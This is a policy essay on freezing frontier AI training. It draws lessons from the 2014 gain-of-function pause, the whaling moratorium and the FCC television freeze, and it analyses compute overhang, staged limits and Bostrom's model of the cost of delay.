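In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. Meanwhile, government advisers commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits and recommended extra review for the riskiest projects. The health department published its review process in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

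The rules came after 38 months, more than twice the length of an 18-month AI freeze, and they didn't settle the argument. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

The government could enforce the 2014 pause by withholding grants, but this gave it little power over privately funded work. The largest AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government would need to control something else they depend on, such as chips or building permits.

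### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments manage whale hunting, voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Its members disagreed about safe catch limits and about whether whaling was acceptable at all. In *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the IWC promised a comprehensive assessment of the moratorium's effects "by 1990 at the latest". But it set catch limits at zero for those first seasons "and thereafter", so the ban would continue unless members agreed on something else.

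According to IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, the scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits, and the commission accepted it. Members then wanted an inspection scheme before they allowed any hunting. In 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* reported that a compromise might lead members to lift the ban the following April. Instead, a working group began designing the inspections in 1994, and members argued for years about observers, DNA records and who should pay. By 2006 the talks had reached an impasse, and the moratorium is still in force 40 years after it began.

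The voting rule helps explain why. In 2005 Japan proposed a set of rules that would have lifted the moratorium, and lost by 23 votes to 29, with five abstentions. The proposal needed 39 votes, three quarters of the 52 cast. If the moratorium had instead expired unless three quarters of voters renewed it, the 23 votes on Japan's side would have been more than the 14 needed to end it.

Some governments avoided the whaling ban by objecting to it or leaving the commission. *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that Norway and Russia kept their formal objections, so the ban doesn't apply to them. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objections in 1987 and 1988, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed hunting in its own waters.

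Opponents of whaling can reasonably call the whaling moratorium a success. But a government that wants AI development to resume eventually would see the moratorium as a reason to distrust a freeze with a review date and no expiry date. An expiry date would make it easier for such a government to join.

### The overhang argument

Another objection to a freeze is that developers could make a dangerous jump when it ends. This argument has four premises:

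1. Chips and methods keep improving during the freeze.
2. The freeze ends completely, or nearly so.
3. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated chips and methods into better models.
4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over time.

Suppose governments stop all frontier training for a year. Over that year, the combined performance of a developer's chips grows 2.5×, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. When the freeze ends, the developer can start a run with 7.5× as much effective compute as before the freeze. Without a freeze, it would have reached the same 7.5× gradually and trained other models along the way.

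If governments freeze construction too, only the methods improve, and the jump is 3×. The size of the jump also depends on whether developers may keep training below a FLOP limit. If so, they can use better methods as soon as they find them, and only the extra chips accumulate.

| Jump when a one-year freeze ends | Companies keep building | Construction is frozen too |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier training | 7.5× | 3× |
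| Training up to a fixed FLOP limit | 2.5× | None |

In the bottom row, the price of a smaller jump is that models improve during the freeze.

A construction freeze also causes a more lasting delay. A developer that comes out of the freeze with 3× instead of 7.5× is about five and a half months behind where it would have been, and stays behind if growth returns to its usual pace. But if chipmakers kept producing chips during the freeze and stored them, the developer would catch up as soon as it had somewhere to plug them in.

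The first premise is probably only partly true, because a freeze would also slow research into methods. If efficiency grew at half its usual exponential rate, the 7.5× jump would shrink to 4.3×. AI Impacts adds that AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a freeze would reduce demand and slow chip progress too. This effect would be weaker if companies still wanted chips to serve customers.

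The second premise fails if permanent rules replace the freeze, because developers can then use the accumulated compute only as far as the new rules allow. The third is more plausible, though even a well-prepared developer would need weeks or months to complete a large training run, and methods that worked in small experiments might fail at full scale.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what people do during the freeze. A jump leaves safety researchers less time with each intermediate model, and everyone else less time to get used to it. But if researchers spent the year building better monitoring, the jump might still be safer than gradual progress without that monitoring.

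### Has this happened to other technologies?

AI Impacts looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

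Other sudden rises had different causes. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but only because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban, partly because investors and talented people would have moved elsewhere.

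This evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Outside events rarely stop a technology and then let it restart freely, so most of the graphs are not tests of the idea. AI developers would also be unusual in having a large, profitable business to support them during the freeze.

American television is a better example of a jump, though AI Impacts doesn't discuss it. In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission stopped licensing new stations while it worked out how to prevent interference between them. It expected to need months but took until April 1952. The number of stations on the air grew from 108 when the freeze ended to more than 300 by early 1954. But most of this growth came from pent-up demand for an existing technology, and the new stations weren't much more advanced than the old ones. The burst of Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 was also a jump, because scientists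 had prepared during the moratorium.

Bostrom still lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He also describes a more extreme version in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could enforce any rule. Historical examples provide little evidence about that possibility. Overhang is best treated as a plausible risk that the exit rules should address, not as a sufficient reason to reject a freeze.

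### Releasing the accumulated compute in stages

Regulators can avoid a sudden jump through a staged release, in which they raise the limit in steps and test the new models before each step. In the example, developers leave the freeze with 7.5× as much effective compute as the limit allows, and this amount keeps growing by about 1.4× every two months. If regulators doubled the limit every two months, developers would be back on the old trend after about 11 months. Doubling it every four months would raise the limit 8× a year, barely faster than the trend, so developers would stay almost a year behind for a long time.

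A regulator that limits FLOP should set the first limit after a freeze below the old level, to allow for better methods. If methods became three times as efficient during the freeze and nobody has used the improvements at scale, developers starting at a third of the old level would produce models about as capable as those from before the freeze, and researchers could compare the two.

The schedule should also say that if a model fails its safety tests, the limit stays where it is until the developers fix the problem. Otherwise the limit would keep rising even after tests had found dangers.

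### What delay costs

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed argument that a long delay would be harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 93 million over 18 months, and he thinks a well-controlled superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. When waiting can make AI safer, the calculation changes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

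*acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

Here *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying today (Bostrom sets it at 2.5%), *m₁* is that chance after a successful launch (about 0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
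| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, it is best not to wait if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best wait is longest when the speed of research is between these extremes.

The 2.5% figure overstates the harm of short delays. It gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are too young to be near death. With 0.75% and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%, and the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years.

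The model also counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that this leaves out people's concern for future generations. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A worldwide vote would have to include people who are old or seriously ill, who have the most to lose by waiting, but Häggström is right that a life-expectancy calculation can't replace consent.

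Bostrom acknowledges in his introduction to the online version that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Including future generations changes the answer greatly. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the risk that some other catastrophe strikes while humanity waits. If other catastrophes had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety work reduced the AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in this model would be when the AI risk fell to about 0.9%. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

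An 18-month freeze would also do less harm than the death toll suggests. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long trials. The main harm would therefore come from delaying superintelligence, and developers would make up some of the lost time if there were a large overhang. Critics can't press both objections at full strength, because a larger jump after the freeze would mean a shorter delay to the benefits.

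### Freezing early or late

Bostrom argues that a pause achieves the most once developers have a dangerous system but haven't fully deployed it. Safety researchers could then study the system and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years.

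Suppose the risk is 20%. If a year of research on today's weaker models cuts it by a tenth, a one-year freeze now lowers it to 18%. If a year of research on the dangerous system cuts it by half, a one-year freeze once that system exists lowers it to 10%. An early freeze could also use up political support, because people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another.

It is hard to know when "late" has arrived. If experts expected a dangerous system between 12 and 36 months from now and thought every month equally likely, a freeze that began in month 20 would have a one-in-three chance of starting too late. A freeze that began in month 12 would be in time, but it would start a year early on average.

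Bostrom prefers a late pause in which the leading developer stops and uses up its lead, because the pause then ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months, which may be too short for the work he has in mind. He suggests that the United States and China could jointly suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Both governments would need time to prepare for those inspections.

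Congress could therefore pass the law early and have the freeze start only when a warning sign appears. The sign could be a model that passes a fixed test of cyberattack ability, or one that does a fixed share of a company's research without help. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as the law passed. But companies might rush to build before the freeze began, so the law would need an early cut-off date for any permanent rights.
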